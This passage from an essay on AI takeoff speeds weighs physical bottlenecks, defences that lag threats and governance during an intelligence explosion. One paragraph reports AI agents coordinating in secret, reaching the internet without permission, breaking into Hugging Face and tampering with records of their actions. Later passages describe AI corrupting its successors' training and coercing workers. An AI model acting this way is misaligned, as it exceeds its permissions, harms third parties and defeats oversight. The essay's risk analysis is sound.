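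These figures are uncertain, and tenfold is probably too high for the first few years. A worker who does everything right still can't make a furnace heat steel twice as fast, and some of the best firms are productive because they own better equipment. But even a twofold gain, which would need no new robots, would be enormous by historical standards.

AI could also skip a stage. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so it would never need hundreds of millions of robots. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks such a technology might take decades to develop. Developing it would require the same kind of slow experiments that put laboratory science second in the order.

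Laws and customs can also delay the automation of digital work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI, although giving legal advice mostly involves reading and writing. It also mentions resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers. AI might therefore transform some laboratories before the average law firm.

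### Cotra's measure of takeoff

The gaps between these stages could last months or decades. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a way to measure how fast the physical stages would go. She starts from the average pace of discovery and improvement over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI became able to do all their intellectual work.

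Cotra describes three kinds of answer:

- **Fast takeoff.** AI improves itself for some months, during which physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superintelligence then needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries.
- **Slow takeoff.** AI still speeds up its own improvement, but only once robots and factories are part of the loop. Physical technology starts to change before AI can do all of the science, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years.
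- **No takeoff.** AI makes research modestly faster, or only makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Without a takeoff, each calendar year brings about one year of progress, or a little more. If AI achieved a century of progress in a month, the rate would be 1,200 years of progress per calendar year. Amodei's forecast for biology works out to about ten, which is far from both.

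Cotra thinks this number explains most of the remaining disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Ten years ago, people who worried about AI usually expected it sooner than people who didn't. Now many of those who aren't worried also expect very capable AI within a few years, but they don't expect it to change the physical world much. (Some of them also use "AGI" for a milder kind of AI, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they would if everyone used the same definition.)

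The rate of technological progress affects, for example, whether the first country with such AI could impose its will on the others. With a six-month lead, its weapons would be half a year ahead if technology advanced at the usual pace, five years ahead if each year brought ten years of progress, and six centuries ahead if each year brought 1,200. The rate also affects the case for slowing down. Cotra would welcome a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200, but a pause would be much less useful if technology were advancing at its usual pace.

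Cotra is near the fast end. Wilbin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, quotes her as seeing a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era, a difference she describes as 10,000 years of progress. That can't be converted directly into her measure, because technology changed very little for most of those 10,000 years.

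*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, offers some support for her explanation. It identifies how quickly AI could gain decisive abilities as one of the disputed points. Two speakers argued that physical constraints would prevent a fast AI takeover, and one argued that bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion. But the study also records doubts that AI can reach general intelligence at all without breakthroughs beyond deep learning. Cotra's question can't cover those doubts, because it assumes AI that can do all the intellectual work.

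It also covers only physical technology. Someone could expect two years of progress per year and still be very worried about attacks on computer systems, or about a small group using AI to take over a government.

### Will organisations set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and the obstacles to using it. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. This group includes some of the AI industry's strongest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI down. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to treat today's institutions as fixed and try to protect them.

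When somebody says that AI will cure most diseases, a common reply is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think the next question is whether people can make trials faster, by testing more in simulation or by changing how regulators work. The rentosertib timetable supports their view, since treating patients takes up only a small part of it.

They have less evidence for the claim that organisations will always be slower than AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, but neither of those could help people reorganise a factory to use it. Their newer evidence is that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. This is a reason to doubt that AI can already run a research programme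 by itself, but we can infer little from it about how long a hospital would take to adopt AI that could.

Cotra could be right about discoveries while Kapoor's group is right about effects on society. Laboratories could make 50 years of progress in one year, and hospitals could take another ten years to use it. But the average speed of adoption is a poor guide to danger. A criminal group doesn't have to retrain its staff or wait for a regulator, and AI companies have adopted AI in their own research much faster than most businesses have.

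### Does physical delay make the transition safe?

Luuk argues that catastrophe scenarios typically require a superintelligence to gain technological supremacy through disruptive inventions, such as advanced nanotechnology or biotechnology. If those inventions take years of experiments, people would have that time to react. Luuk limits the argument to takeoffs that depend on physical experiments, and accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields.

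The order of events might also help. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Governments could see the effects of one superhuman ability and test their safeguards against it. The later stages of takeoff would also be hard to hide, because mines, power stations and robot factories are much easier to spot than a change to an algorithm.

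AI also still depends on people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of them to keep today's AI systems running, counting everyone needed to produce the chips and power. Until machines can do all of that work, an AI that killed everyone would soon shut down too. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee points to the knowledge that workers in chip plants have never written down. He thinks that if those workers all disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work by then, because it is profitable, or that AI will be able to work it out by trial and error.

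These are good reasons to think that physical delay lowers some risks, especially sudden extinction, but much weaker reasons to think the transition would be safe.

A narrow ability can be dangerous by itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI could pose significant risks in computer security, biology and persuasion before it counts as general under any definition, so the warning might come at the same time as the harm. The public might also get no warning at all, because a company can use a powerful system internally for some time before releasing it. Chan and colleagues think much of AI research could be automated without outsiders noticing.

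Some harm also needs no new physical technology. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its AI agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They did all of this with existing computers and networks. Power could also shift without new physical technology. Seizing control of a state normally requires many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce that number.

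People can also do physical work for an AI. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and follow instructions from an earpiece, at least a decade before robots could replace those people. He hopes they wouldn't put up with it. People's protection then depends on how many of them the AI needs. Cotra worries about the point at which a few thousand would be enough, because an AI might be able to bribe or coerce that many. Lee doubts the number would fall that low, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world.

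Even if an AI needed millions of workers, they could stop it only if they knew what their work was for and could refuse together. A copper miner today doesn't know where most of the copper goes. If the orders came from an ordinary company and the pay arrived on time, few people would have a reason to refuse.

### Defences can be slower than threats

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but physical bottlenecks would delay the vaccines more. Chan and colleagues note that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Even if AI designed the vaccine in an afternoon, that work would still take months or longer.

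The order in which abilities arrive could make the mismatch worse, for instance if AI became skilled at biology before developers had good safeguards against misuse. Many abilities also help both attackers and defenders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) gives the example of AI that finds software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit.

A response that takes longer than the gap between new threats doesn't always leave defenders further and further behind, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the timing problem as

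τ_AI < τ_response

where τ_AI is the time between important new abilities coming into use and τ_response is the time needed to assess one and respond. Suppose a new ability arrives every three months and a response takes a year. If people can work on several responses at once, there are always about four abilities without a response, but the number doesn't grow. If they can handle only one at a time, the backlog grows by three a year. Existing safeguards may also cover some of the new abilities already, and a developer can hold back a model until its safeguards are ready.

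Computer security should be the easiest place for defenders to keep up, because they can use the same AI as attackers and send out repairs over the internet. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) finds that extra investment by both sides tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders haven't repaired.

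| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI eventually favours defenders in the middle column, but never in the last. The outcome depends on how quickly people can make and install repairs, and there is now some evidence about that.

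In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

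The true picture is probably better than that. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the record covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Cornelißen also thinks that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. Not every finding needs a repair, either. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

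Even good reports need someone to deal with them. In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in one night about radare2, a tool for analysing software. None were false positives, but radare2 is a hobby project with one maintainer and more than a million lines of code, and its policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours. Mozilla had over 100 developers for similar work on its Firefox browser, and they shipped 271 fixes after about two months. AI can write many repairs too, but people still have to check that a repair doesn't break something else.

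Meanwhile, defenders have less time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw from public clues, so projects need to release fixes faster. In all these cases, the obstacles are a shortage of people and slow procedures, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of what sets the pace but also gives reason to doubt that slow organisations make the world safer.

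### Who decides during the physical stage?

Suppose a 17-month software intelligence explosion comes first, and building a large robot workforce then takes another nine years. That is long enough for several elections, a treaty and a system of inspections. If people still control the AI when construction begins, and the public knows what it can do, the delay would be very valuable.

But some of the most important decisions would come during the 17 months, including what goals to train into the AI, who may give it orders and which safeguards it must have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the difficulty of deciding quickly by imagining the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because technology has sped up tenfold and people haven't,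 it is as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help a lot, but leaders would have to be able to trust the advice, and they would still need time to understand it and agree on what to do.

People could also lose control without noticing. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to spot problems, and that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend could tamper with the training of its successors. If people lost control during the digital stage, the slow physical stage would only delay the visible effects. New factories and power stations would look like ordinary economic growth, and the companies and governments benefiting from them would be reluctant to stop building.

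The public would get more warning in Cotra's slow takeoff scenario than in her fast one. In the slow scenario, people would see robots and automated factories spreading before AI could do all of the science. In the fast one, physical technology would barely change until superintelligence already existed, so people who waited for visible effects before responding would respond too late.

Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before an explosion starts, since legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. They suggest, as one option, limiting how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, which would slow the digital stage. Kapoor and colleagues expect slower change but also want preparation, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Some of the defences that take longest to set up are the easiest to start early, because a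 government can build spare vaccine factories or pay the maintainers of important software without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.
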